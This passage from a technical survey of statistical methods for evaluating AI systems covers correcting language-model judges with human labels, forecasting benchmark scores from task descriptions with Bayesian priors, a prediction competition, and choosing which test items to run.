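In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. Each dataset has 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, translations of them by 11 to 17 systems, and human scores for the translations. Gao and colleagues treated the average of all these scores as the truth. They then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with only automatic scores, and used these to estimate the difference in quality between pairs of systems.

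One of the automatic scores came from GEMBA, a language-model judge. The 95% intervals based on GEMBA alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The intervals corrected with human scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

When the judge grades far more texts than people do, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ². To compare two systems, ρ must be the correlation between human and automatic score *differences* on the same text. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40% of the labels. A judge can give each system a sensible average score but still have a low correlation on these differences, in which case it saves few labels.

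Gao and colleagues also found that evaluators should score both systems on the same texts. Using different texts for each system would have raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

The usual significance test can produce too many false positives when there are few labels. This happened in simulations with occasional extreme scores, partly because the evaluator has to estimate λ and the variance from the same small sample. A permutation test, which randomly flips the signs of the differences to see what chance alone would produce, was more reliable but less able to detect real differences.

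### Why a judge may not beat twice the data

A judge is most useful when it is better at grading than the system is at the task. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the system, no method of correcting its grades can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

For pass/fail grades, we can derive the limit from the tuned variance. Assume that people label a random sample, that the judge does better than chance, and that its grades are right no more often than the system's answers are. If the system fails on a share q of the questions, the judge must be wrong on at least a share q of its grades. The correlation is then highest if the judge catches every failure and makes all its mistakes by failing good answers. In that best case,

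ρ² = (1 − 2q) / (2(1 − q))

The labels are then equivalent to 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as many labels, which simplifies to 2(1 − q), twice the system's success rate. This factor is always below 2, and the real gain is usually much smaller because judges also pass some bad answers.

| Success rate of system and accuracy of judge | Largest possible value of 100 labels | Value if the judge's errors are half of each kind |
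|---|---|---|
| 60% | 120 | 103 |
| 80% | 160 | 116 |
| 95% | 190 | 129 |

If a judge is right 95% of the time and the system it grades also succeeds 95% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as the system. We can then learn little from its grades about how often the system fails.

This limit is a serious problem for evaluating the most advanced systems, because the available judges are often older or weaker than the system. It doesn't apply to our example, where the judge was right on 88% of the answers and the system on 70%. Evaluators can also avoid it when grading is easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference solution or can run the system's code. But grading isn't easier if the judge has to solve a research problem to know whether a solution is right.

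### Correcting separately for easy and hard cases

A judge is usually more reliable on some answers than on others. *Stratification* divides the answers into groups, or strata, estimates the pass rate in each with its own correction, and averages the results weighted by group size. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues combined stratification with PPI in 2024.

Suppose the judge reports high confidence on half of the 5,000 answers. It wrongly passes 2% of the answers in that half and makes no other mistakes there. In the other half, it wrongly passes 18% and wrongly fails 4%. The overall error rates are the same as before. If people grade 50 answers from each half, the standard error stays at about 3.4 points. If they grade 24 from the confident half and 76 from the other, it falls to 3.0 points. Matching that precision without a judge would take about 235 randomly chosen labels. Most of the benefit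 in this example comes from labelling more answers from the half where the judge is less reliable.

Very small strata bring back the problem with small samples. With 24 labels and a 2% error rate, there is a 62% chance of seeing no disagreement, and the usual formula would then imply that the judge is perfect on that half.

A judge can also be informative on some answers and misleading on others, so that the two effects cancel. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the automatic score rises with the true value on one half of the cases and falls on the other. The overall correlation is zero, so power tuning gives the score no weight. Using the score only on the first half reduces the variance by up to 16%. In practice, evaluators have to use the labelled data to find where the score is informative, which is difficult with only a few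 dozen labels.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

There is an older way to correct a judge. Rogan and Gladen developed it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. For a judge, the *sensitivity* Se is the share of good answers that it passes, and the *specificity* Sp is the share of bad answers that it fails. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's pass rate is

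θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (judge's pass rate + Sp − 1) / J, where J = Se + Sp − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. In our example, the judge passed 68 of 70 good answers and failed 20 of 30 bad ones, so Se is 97%, Sp is 67% and J is 0.64. The corrected pass rate is 73%. Its standard error is about 4.4 points, only slightly below the 4.6 points from the human grades alone, mainly because only 30 answers determine the specificity.

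The difference estimator with power tuning is therefore the better choice for a single system with its own labels. Error-rate correction is attractive because it might let the evaluator reuse the same labels for other systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines when such reuse is safe.

| | Difference estimator | Error-rate correction |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | The labelled answers are a random sample of this system's answers | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the labelled and unlabelled answers |
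| Labels for a new system | Needed | Not needed if the assumption holds |
| Effect of a weak judge | With tuning, the estimate approaches the human-only one | Errors grow in proportion to 1/J |

When the judge's error rates are the same for two systems, the gap between the pass rates it gives them is J times the real gap. Any method that reuses one system's labels for the other must therefore divide by J to recover the real gap. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes error-rate correction when it reuses labels this way.

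### When the judge's errors differ between systems

Suppose the judge passes 85% of a second system's answers. With the error rates from the first system, the corrected pass rate is 81%, 8 points above the first system's. But the second system may write more convincing wrong answers. If the judge rejects only 50% of them instead of 67%, the true pass rate is 74% and the lead is about 1 point, so most of the apparent lead would come from the additional wrong answers the judge passed.

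In general, if an evaluator corrects system A with error rates from system B, the bias is

(θ × ΔSe − (1 − θ) × ΔSp) / J

Here θ is A's true pass rate, ΔSe and ΔSp are A's values minus B's, and J is B's.

Fiedler tested the methods on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and graded whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The trusted labels came from a random third of the questions.

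On the biology questions, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
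| Error rates from Qwen for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Correcting the comparison with shared error rates made it much worse than leaving it uncorrected. With the same total number of labels, PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead by 9 or 10 points. Doubling its labels narrowed the intervals but barely changed the estimates, which made the error clearer. All these estimates use one random split of the questions, so an unlucky set of labelled questions may have affected them all, though a miss this large would be rare.

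Fiedler recommends reporting each system's J and the difference in J between systems, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. These checks gave a clear warning on biology but not on mathematics, where the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Gemma's true lead there was 0.3 points, but the shared correction put it at −8.9 points with one judge and −5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ gave −0.9 and −0.8, with intervals that included the true value. We would therefore not share error rates between systems when the expected gap is small, even if the checks find no problem.

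### Known and bounded error rates

Information about the judge from outside the sample could, in principle, save far more labels than PPI does. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the variance for an evaluator who knows both error rates exactly:

(Var(y) / n) × 1 / (1 + ρ² × N/n)

In our example, the standard error would fall from 3.3 points to 0.9. But if the evaluator assumed a specificity of 57% when it was really 67%, the estimate would be nearly 5 points too low, and more grades from the judge would not correct this error.

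Shen and colleagues propose a compromise. They estimate the pass rate and the judge's error rates together by maximum likelihood, but restrict the error rates to ranges that the labelled data make plausible. These ranges are 75% Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior. If the judge caught 20 of 30 bad answers, for example, its specificity would have to be between about 56% and 75%. The restriction changes the estimate only when the best-fitting error rates fall outside their ranges.

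The gains were modest on two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe model responses, where the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods. A version stratified by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best competing method, mostly when labels were scarce. The method uses the same labels to set the ranges and to fit the estimate, and Shen and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this reuse. The systems tested on these datasets were small, older models, so it is unclear how much the method would help with current ones.

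Uncertainty about the judge's error rates is a particular problem when an evaluator must show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit into a limit on the failure rate measured by the judge, then lowers the new limit to allow for that uncertainty.

Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 25%, and the judge flags 16 of 20 failures and 4 of 80 good answers in the labelled sample. If a system fails exactly 25% of the time, the judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 24%, of its answers. With 10,000 further answers graded by the judge and a 5% risk of wrongly approving such a system, the flagged rate must be below 19.0%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 19%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, a system with a true failure rate of 24% could pass. With the 100 human labels alone, the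 observed failure rate would have to be below 18%, so in this case the 10,000 automatic grades raise the passing threshold by only about one percentage point.

Feng and colleagues found that versions of PPI were better at approving systems that really were below the limit. They still prefer to model the error rates, because this shows evaluators what kind of judge they need.

### Rankings without any trusted grades

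An evaluator who only wants to rank systems might be able to use a judge without human labels. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that, with enough data, pass/fail grades from a single judge rank systems correctly if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. Under those conditions, a system with a higher true pass rate also has a higher pass rate from the judge.

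This guarantee does not extend to scales with three or more levels. Suppose a judge correctly gives poor answers 1 point but gives 3 points to both acceptable answers, which deserve 2, and excellent ones, which deserve 3. A system whose answers are all acceptable averages 3 points from the judge, but its true average is 2. Another system, with 20% poor and 80% excellent answers, averages 2.6 on both scales. The judge ranks the two systems in the wrong order even though it applies the same scoring rule to both.

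Vossler and colleagues also varied their assumptions about judge quality on five benchmarks. The rankings were stable on some, including the science test GPQA, but not on the mathematics test Omni-MATH. Judges may also favour their own answers, which breaks the assumption of equal error rates. With pass/fail grades and at least two judges and four systems, an evaluator can still recover the ranking if each judge has the same error rates for all systems other than itself. Fiedler's biology results show that a judge's error rates can differ even between two ordinary models, and an evaluator without trusted grades for each system would have no direct way to detect the difference.

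## Predicting results on a new test from its description, a prior and a few outcomes

Item response models and tables of scores can predict a system's result on a test only if other systems have already taken it. No system has taken a new test yet, a situation forecasters call a *cold start*. The evaluator still has the text of the tasks, a description of the test and the system's results on other tests. A *learned predictor*, a model trained on past evaluations, can forecast the result from this information, and the evaluator can then correct the forecast with a few runs.

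### Difficulty from the text of a task

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, estimate an item's difficulty from its wording instead of from other systems' results. They use the Rasch model, which is the item response formula with every item's discrimination set to 1, so the chance of passing depends only on the system's ability minus the item's difficulty, z. The method has three steps:

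1. Put a short description of the dataset in front of each question, and use a language model (Llama 3 8B) to convert the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding.
2. Calculate z as a weighted sum of those numbers.
3. Choose the weights that make the recorded passes and failures of many models most likely.

The same weights apply to every question, so we can predict a new question's difficulty without running any system on it. If a system has an ability of 1 and the predicted difficulties of three new questions are 0, 1 and 2.5, its chances of passing them are 73%, 50% and 18%.

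Truong and colleagues used results from 172 language models on 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. They measured predictive accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. An ordinary Rasch model, which estimates each question's difficulty from the language models' answers to it, reached 0.83 on hidden answers. A version that predicted difficulty from the question's text fitted about as well on most datasets.

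This result is weaker evidence about new tests than it seems. The comparison split each dataset into training and test parts, so the predictor had already seen questions from the same dataset. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, not their level. Suppose a predictor gives easy items 90% and hard items 70%, when the true rates are 50% and 20%. Its AUC is the same as if it had given the true rates, but it overestimates the average score by 45 percentage points if the two kinds of item are equally common.

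The system's ability can also be predicted. Truong and colleagues modelled it as a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of the computing power used in training, using data for 67 models. The AUC was 0.82 for models and questions left out of the fit and 0.84 for those included. Developers of leading models now rarely publish how much computing power they used, so an evaluator would usually estimate ability from scores on other tests. Much of the predictive power in these experiments came from the difficulty of the questions, which an evaluator with a new test doesn't know.

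Asking a capable language model how hard an item is gives mixed results. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each labelled easy, medium or hard for human students, and tested the models on 217 of them. GPT-5.4 labelled 92% of the medium questions easy, and only 5% of the hard ones hard. The older GPT-4.1 did better, labelling 62% of the questions correctly at its best setting. ConvBERT, a small language model they trained on 1,010 of the labelled questions, labelled 60% correctly. It had the best score on their main measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, but with 217 test questions its lead over GPT-4.1 could easily be chance.

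Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models suffer from a "curse of knowledge", meaning that they don't account for what a weaker test-taker would find difficult. The rank correlations suggest, more specifically, that GPT-5 could order the questions by difficulty nearly as well as GPT-4.1 but put almost all of them too low on the scale. At default settings, GPT-5's labels had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the true levels, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4.1, yet it labelled none of the questions hard. Telling it to answer as a weak student considerably improved its agreement with the true levels.

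These labels describe difficulty for people, and AI systems may fail different questions. We still expect the same kind of error when a model rates tasks for other AI systems. A few real outcomes can correct the overall level of the ratings more easily than their order.

### Whole scores from a description

In *Look Before You Leap*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could predict the overall score on a test without seeing any of its items. They collected 2,290 results from published papers. For each result, a language model wrote a description of the task, how the data were collected, the scoring method and the prompt, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. The predictor then estimated the score on a scale from 0 to 100. In one example, it predicted that GPT-4.1 would score 32 on a test of choosing a method for solving differential equations, and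 the reported score was 21.7.

Two thirds of the results came from papers published between January and September 2025, after the predictors' training data ended. The mean absolute errors on those 1,523 results, in points, were:

| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| The average of all the scores, every time | 23.0 |
| Scores of tests with similar descriptions | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, an open model | 19.6 |
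| GPT-5 | 14.6 |

GPT-5 also predicted scores more accurately than seven specialists in the field (six graduate students and a professor), who each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions. Their mean error was 19.6 points, compared with 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same 140 results.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out memorised answers. GPT-5's built-in web search often turned up the papers that contained the results, and about 70% of those papers were identifiable in an audit, so they gave GPT-5 a search tool that excluded them. They also ran a trial on 79 results from 52 papers released in September 2025, making each forecast before search engines had indexed the paper. GPT-5 with web search had a mean error of 14.0 points, compared with 25.5 for predicting the average. The error was 9.3 points for the 23 forecasts in which GPT-5 stated more than 50% confidence.

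For an evaluator, the main weakness is that nearly all of the 2025 results are for GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two older models whose strengths researchers had described at length before the predictor's training ended. A forecast for a new system would lack that background, and Park and colleagues name new models with few earlier evaluations as a problem for future work. Only 63 of the results were from safety tests, and the mean error on those was 15.8 points.

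### The forecast as a prior

The simplest way to combine a forecast with a few runs is to use it as the mean of a Beta prior. Suppose the predictor gives a success rate of 75% for a new test, and the system then succeeds in 2 of 7 runs. With a concentration of κ = 6, the update from past results and new trials gives

(6 × 0.75 + 2) / (6 + 7) = 0.50

With κ = 2, the estimate is (2 × 0.75 + 2) / (2 + 7), or 0.39. The seven runs alone would give 0.29. This *hybrid estimate* therefore depends heavily on κ, and the runs provide little evidence about which value is right. Under the prior with κ = 6, the probability of 2 or fewer successes in 7 runs is about 6%, which is low but doesn't prove that the forecast was bad.

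We can estimate a suitable κ from the forecast errors that Park and colleagues report. If the errors are roughly normal, a mean absolute error of 14.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 18.3 points, and for a forecast of 75% the concentration formula gives κ = 0.1875 / 0.183² − 1, or about 4.6. GPT-5's most confident forecasts of accuracy scores had an error of 9.9 points, which gives a κ of about 11 for the same forecast. The baseline that always predicts the average had an error of 23.0 points, which gives a κ of about 2 if the average is 50%.

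A forecast of this quality thus gives about as much information as five runs. Knowing only how scores usually vary gives about as much as two, so the forecast saves around three runs. That saving may be large if each run costs $9,000, and the forecast costs almost nothing, but it can't replace a set of 20 runs.

### Correcting the level and keeping the order

The Beta prior uses only the forecast of the average. A predictor that gives each item its own probability has more to offer, especially when the attempted items are unusually hard or easy. We can keep this information by letting the outcomes move all the predictions together:

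logit pᵢ = f(xᵢ) + δ

Here xᵢ is what the evaluator knows about the system and item i, f(xᵢ) is the predictor's forecast on the logit scale, and δ is a shift that applies to the whole test. Before any runs, δ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. After some runs, its most probable value satisfies

(observed successes) − (successes expected with the shift) = δ / τ²

If the system does worse than predicted, δ is negative and every prediction falls. The predicted order of the items from easiest to hardest stays the same.

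Suppose the system attempts four easy items, each with a forecast success rate of 90%, and three hard ones, each with a forecast of 55%. The forecasts add up to 5.25 expected successes out of 7, or 75%, but the system achieves 2. The table gives the corrected predictions for different values of τ.

| τ | δ | Easy items | Hard items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forecast only) | 0 | 90% | 55% | 75% |
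| 0.5 | −0.6 | 83% | 40% | 64% |
| 1 | −1.4 | 69% | 23% | 49% |
| 2 | −2.1 | 53% | 13% | 36% |
| Unlimited | −2.5 | 43% | 9% | 29% |

The averages for τ = 1 and τ = 2 are close to what the Beta prior gave with κ = 6 and κ = 2. The two methods give different estimates when the attempted items don't represent the whole test. If all seven runs had been on hard items, with 2 successes as before, the Beta prior would still give 50%. With τ = 1, the shift would be only −0.7, because the predicted number of successes on those items was already below four. The estimate for a test with the original mix of easy and hard items would be 63%.

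The correction relies on the predictor having the order right. For a given set of attempted items, δ depends only on the number of successes, so two successes on hard items produce the same shift as two on easy items. If the order were right, however, both successes would fall on hard items only about 1 time in 140. An evaluator who saw that should suspect the predictor, and could add a slope β:

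logit pᵢ = β f(xᵢ) + δ

Setting β = 1 keeps the predicted differences between items unchanged, and β = 0 removes them. A handful of runs can't determine both β and δ, so β also needs a prior, probably centred a little below 1 because predicted differences tend to be too large on unfamiliar data.

### Measuring the predictor's error

The right values of κ and τ depend on how wrong the predictor is on tests it has never seen. To measure this, the evaluator leaves out one past test at a time, trains the predictor on the others, and compares its forecast for the missing test with the actual success rate. If mⱼ is the forecast for test j, then

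κ = (average of mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)) / (mean squared error) − 1

As with past systems, the evaluator should first subtract the part of the squared error that comes from chance in the recorded success rates.

The predictor's error on its own training tests is too small, because the fitting process chose its parameters to reproduce those results. Suppose the average of m(1 − m) is 0.20, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 20 points on left-out tests but 8 points on training tests. The left-out tests give κ = 0.20 / 0.04 − 1 = 4, while the training tests give about 30. For a forecast of 75% and 2 successes in 7 runs, the results are:

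| Source of κ | κ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-out tests | 4 | 45% | 19% to 74% |
| Training tests | 30 | 66% | about 50% to 80% |

With the training error, the evaluator would conclude that the system probably succeeds more often than not, on evidence that points the other way.

The evaluator should leave out whole tests rather than individual items, because training on other items from the same test would give the predictor information about the test's difficulty, which it has to estimate in a cold start. Variants of a test should be left out together, since a predictor trained on results from the English version can predict results on a translation fairly well. If the system to be evaluated is also new, the evaluator should leave out systems too, preferably by date, so that the predictor always forecasts later systems from earlier ones.

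For the shift model, the evaluator finds the δ that would have corrected the total on each left-out test. The standard deviation of these shifts, after allowing for chance, is τ. Suppose the shifts for five tests are −1.2, −0.4, 0.3, −0.9 and 0.2. The average is −0.4, which means the predictor tends to be too optimistic, so the prior for δ should be centred on −0.4 instead of 0. The standard deviation is about 0.7, but five tests are too few to estimate reliably how much a predictor's errors vary, so a cautious evaluator would use a larger value.

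### Priors built from AI-generated data

A language model can also supply a prior by generating imaginary results, such as simulated answers or guessed grades. Misra's "trust parameter" limits the weight of such data. *Supercharging Bayesian Inference with Reliable AI-Informed Priors* (Choi and O'Hagan, 2026) instead uses real data to correct the generated data before building the prior.

They express the prior's strength as a ratio γ. With n real observations, the prior has the weight of γn further ones, so κ = γn for a success rate. When n is large and the target is an average, the bias in the estimate is approximately

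(γ / (1 + γ)) × (average of the generated data − true average)

If the generated results have a success rate of 75%, the true rate is 55%, and γ = 1, the estimate will be 10 points too high on average. Extra runs don't reduce this bias if the evaluator keeps γ at 1, because the weight of the generated data grows with the amount of real data.

To reduce the bias, Choi and O'Hagan recommend *quantile mapping* for numerical outcomes. The method compares generated and real values for the cases that have both, and replaces each generated value with the real value of the same rank. If the median generated value is 60 and the median real value is 50, a generated value of 60 becomes 50.

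They tested this on problems outside AI evaluation. One was to estimate the 25th percentile of 61,150 gene-expression measurements, using 250 to 1,000 real measurements and predictions for the rest. At γ = 1, 90% intervals from the uncorrected prior almost never contained the true value. On census data about age and income, coverage with the uncorrected prior got worse as real data were added. Correcting the prior brought coverage close to 90% in both cases, and the intervals were about as good as those from PPI++, which corrects the final estimate instead.

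In another test, a model had to classify the skin diseases of 73 patients. It learned from 58 patients with a known diagnosis and 235 for whom GPT-5.5 had guessed one. Adding the raw guesses raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and only within a narrow range of the prior's strength, γ. Corrected guesses raised accuracy by up to 4.9 points and helped at every strength tried, from 0.01 to 64. An evaluator who can correct a prior therefore has less need to choose its strength precisely.

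Even the smallest of these experiments had 58 real labels. With seven runs, the evaluator can estimate little more than a shift in level, and should not count the runs again as new evidence after using them to correct the prior. Suppose the evaluator lowers a forecast of 75% to 29% to match 2 successes in 7 runs, gives it a κ of 6 and then updates it with the same runs. The estimate stays at 29%, but the interval is as narrow as it would be with 13 runs. Choi and O'Hagan reduce this problem by fitting the correction many times to random resamples of the real data, so that the final interval includes the uncertainty in the correction. With so few runs, we think it is better to learn the correction from earlier tests and keep the new runs for the update.

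### A competition on unseen benchmarks

The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition, a public contest, measures how well such predictions work when the tests are hidden from the forecasters. NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, lists it among the competitions accepted for the year. *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by AIMS, a Stanford research lab that studies AI measurement, sets out the rules.

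Teams submit a program. For each combination of a system and an item, the program must give the probability that the system succeeds, without running it. The program receives:

- the system's name, provider, release date, test software and reasoning setting
- the text of the item, further attributes, and any tools or other agents involved
- an anonymous code that shows which items come from the same benchmark

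AIMS randomly assigned each benchmark to a public training pool or a private test pool, so every scored item comes from a benchmark outside the training pool. Teams may use pretrained models, but each run is limited to eight hours and the program may not search the web.

The program can also learn from a few outcomes. For each pair of a system and a benchmark with at least 80 items, the platform sets aside half of the items for scoring and reveals results only from the other half. It scores the predictions after revealing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 outcomes. (A program may choose which outcomes to see, and otherwise they are random.) The final score for a pair is a weighted average of the six Brier scores:

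0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

Lower is better, as with any Brier score, and each pair counts equally. The budgets are weighted as in the area under a curve with the budgets plotted at equal spacing, so going from 0 to 1 outcome matters as much as going from 15 to 31. This suits expensive tests, where the evaluator may never do more than seven runs.

During development, each submission is scored on a new sample of at most 1,000 system–item combinations, enough for only 12 pairs if each pair needs 80 items. For the final ranking, AIMS will score all teams on the same sample, rerun the submitted code and assess a technical report.

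AIMS's competition has no final ranking yet because submissions close on 20 November 2026 (*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*). An early AIMS announcement, *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026), gave a deadline in August and said there would be winners in September.

### An entry that ignores the text

One entrant has already published its method and results. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, from a team at Tsinghua University and Delft University of Technology, describes the entry with κ fixed at 2. The program doesn't use an item's text and gives every item in a benchmark the same probability.

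The prior mean comes from 17.7 million public responses. For each of 301 models, it is the model's average success rate across the public benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted equally. For any other model, it is the overall average of 50.7%. The program then updates this mean with any outcomes the platform reveals for that system and benchmark.

The program scored 0.188 in its single online evaluation, by the team's own report. It scored 0.200 on a public panel of 79 pairs from 42 benchmarks, averaged over eight random choices of the revealed outcomes. For the panel test, the team recalculated each prior mean without the benchmark in question or its relatives. The gap between the two scores is too small to show that the program does better on hidden benchmarks, because the average over 12 pairs would typically differ by about 0.02 from one sample to the next if success rates vary as widely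 there as on the panel.

The team also repeated the panel test with other priors.

| Prior mean | κ | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| From public results | 0.5 | 0.2082 |
| From public results | 1 | 0.2024 |
| From public results | 2 | 0.2003 |
| From public results | 8 | 0.2094 |
| From public results | 32 | 0.2288 |
| 10% for every pair | 2 | 0.2420 |
| 50% for every pair | 2 | 0.1996 |
| 90% for every pair | 2 | 0.2320 |

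A prior mean of 50% for every pair did as well as a prior mean computed from 17.7 million public responses. Before any outcome was observed, the public results did not improve predictions: their Brier score was 0.253, against 0.250 for always predicting 50%. This is partly because the program had no suitable record of the model for 46 of the 79 pairs, so it used the overall average, which is close to 50%. But a model's average on other benchmarks also predicts its result on a new one poorly, because benchmarks differ widely in difficulty and, on some safety benchmarks, a "success" means that an attack on the model worked.

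The sweep over κ supports a weak prior when the prior mean is this uninformative, but it doesn't show that κ = 2 is right for a better predictor. The team had also repeatedly examined this panel and tuned on it, so the best score is probably slightly optimistic, although a formula with so little to adjust can't overfit much.

### Where a learned predictor could do better

A predictor can beat this entry only by forecasting a new benchmark's level more accurately or by telling its easy items from its hard ones. The two abilities help at different budgets.

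Let F be the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is a system's true success rate on a benchmark. A program that knew every p exactly but nothing about individual items would have a Brier score of F. If the program instead learns p from n outcomes and a Beta prior that correctly describes the variation, its expected score is

F × (1 + 1 / (κ + n))

With κ = 2 and F = 0.169, this formula matches the entry's six scores on the public panel to within 0.004. A perfect forecast of the level would therefore have lowered the entry's average score from 0.200 to about 0.169, and four fifths of that reduction would have come from the budgets of 0, 1 and 3 outcomes.

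No predictor forecasts the level perfectly, so the middle column of the next table assumes forecasts as informative as five trials, about GPT-5's accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiment. The last column adds knowledge of individual items. If a predictor's probabilities are calibrated and vary between the items of a benchmark with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the Brier score falls by 0.15², or 0.0225, at every budget.

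| Outcomes revealed | Published entry | Better forecast of the level | Better level and item differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.253 | 0.203 | 0.180 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.175 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.190 | 0.168 |
| 7 | 0.187 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| 15 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.155 |
| 31 | 0.174 | 0.174 | 0.151 |
| Weighted average | 0.200 | 0.187 | 0.165 |

The last two columns are our calculations, not results. Forecasts may well be less accurate in the competition than in Park and colleagues' experiment, because the program is given single items instead of a description of the whole benchmark, and the systems include many besides GPT-4 and GPT-4o. No one has shown that a predictor can assign probabilities that vary by 15 points across the items of an unseen benchmark and stay calibrated. If the probabilities vary this much but are unrelated to the results, they raise the Brier score by 0.0225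 instead of lowering it.

A forecast of the average score is most useful to an evaluator limited to three runs or fewer, and it hardly matters after 15. Predicting which tasks are hard remains useful however many runs there are, because results from other tasks don't show whether the next one is hard. An evaluator who has 15 runs of a costly test and wants to predict the result of each remaining task should therefore put more effort into predicting which tasks are hard than into predicting the average score.

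## Choosing which tests to run and when to stop

An evaluator who can do only 15 runs on a test with 200 tasks has to decide which tasks to use. Results from comparable systems can help by showing which tasks have predictable outcomes. The evaluator also has to decide when to stop, because the answer may be clear after 8 runs or still in doubt after 15.

### How much one item can tell

In the two-parameter item response model, the expected *information* that an item gives about a system's ability is

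a² × P(1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the system's chance of passing it. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is about one divided by the square root of the total. P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5. The table uses a discrimination of 1.5.

| Chance of passing, P | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
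|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 31 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 499 |

On average, evaluators learn almost nothing about a new system from an item that every comparable system passes. A failure would be surprising, but it would very rarely happen.

The formula requires a rough estimate of the system's ability, because an item that is too easy for a leading system may be ideal for a weaker one. Adaptive tests update this estimate after each answer and then pick the next item. These tests also depend on the items' fitted discriminations, which strongly affect the result because the formula squares them. The discrimination estimates tend to be too high for the items ranked highest, so an evaluator who picks those items will get less information than the formula predicts.

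### Why the chosen items give a misleading average

Informative tasks are usually atypical, so a system's average score on them can differ from its score on the whole test. Suppose a test has four tasks, and comparable systems pass tasks A and B 95% of the time and tasks C and D 50% of the time. The new system would pass A, B and C and fail D, so its true score is 75%. An evaluator who runs only C and D, the informative tasks, gets an average of 50%.

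Choosing at random but favoring C and D doesn't solve the problem. If each draw has a 10% chance of picking A, 10% of picking B, 40% of picking C and 40% of picking D, the average result approaches 60% as the number of draws grows.

*Inverse-probability weighting* removes this bias by giving more weight to results from tasks that were unlikely to be chosen. With N tasks, a result z (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) from a task with selection probability q counts as z / (Nq). A pass on A counts as 1 / (4 × 0.1) = 2.5, and a pass on C as 1 / (4 × 0.4) = 0.625. The expected value is 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.75, the true score. The method works only if every task has some chance of selection, because weighting cannot recover the results of tasks that are never run.

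Weighting alone makes the estimate very noisy, because a few results count for so much. The evaluator can reduce the noise by weighting only the prediction errors, as in the difference estimator for automatic grades. If p is the predicted chance of passing the chosen task, each draw contributes

(average prediction over all N tasks) + (z − p) / (Nq)

In the example, the average prediction is 72.5%. A pass on A contributes 0.725 + 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.85, and a failure on D contributes 0.725 − 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.41. The next table compares the methods.

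| How tasks are drawn | How results are combined | Average in the long run | Standard deviation of one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | Plain average | 75% | 43 points |
| Preference for C and D | Plain average | 60% | 49 points |
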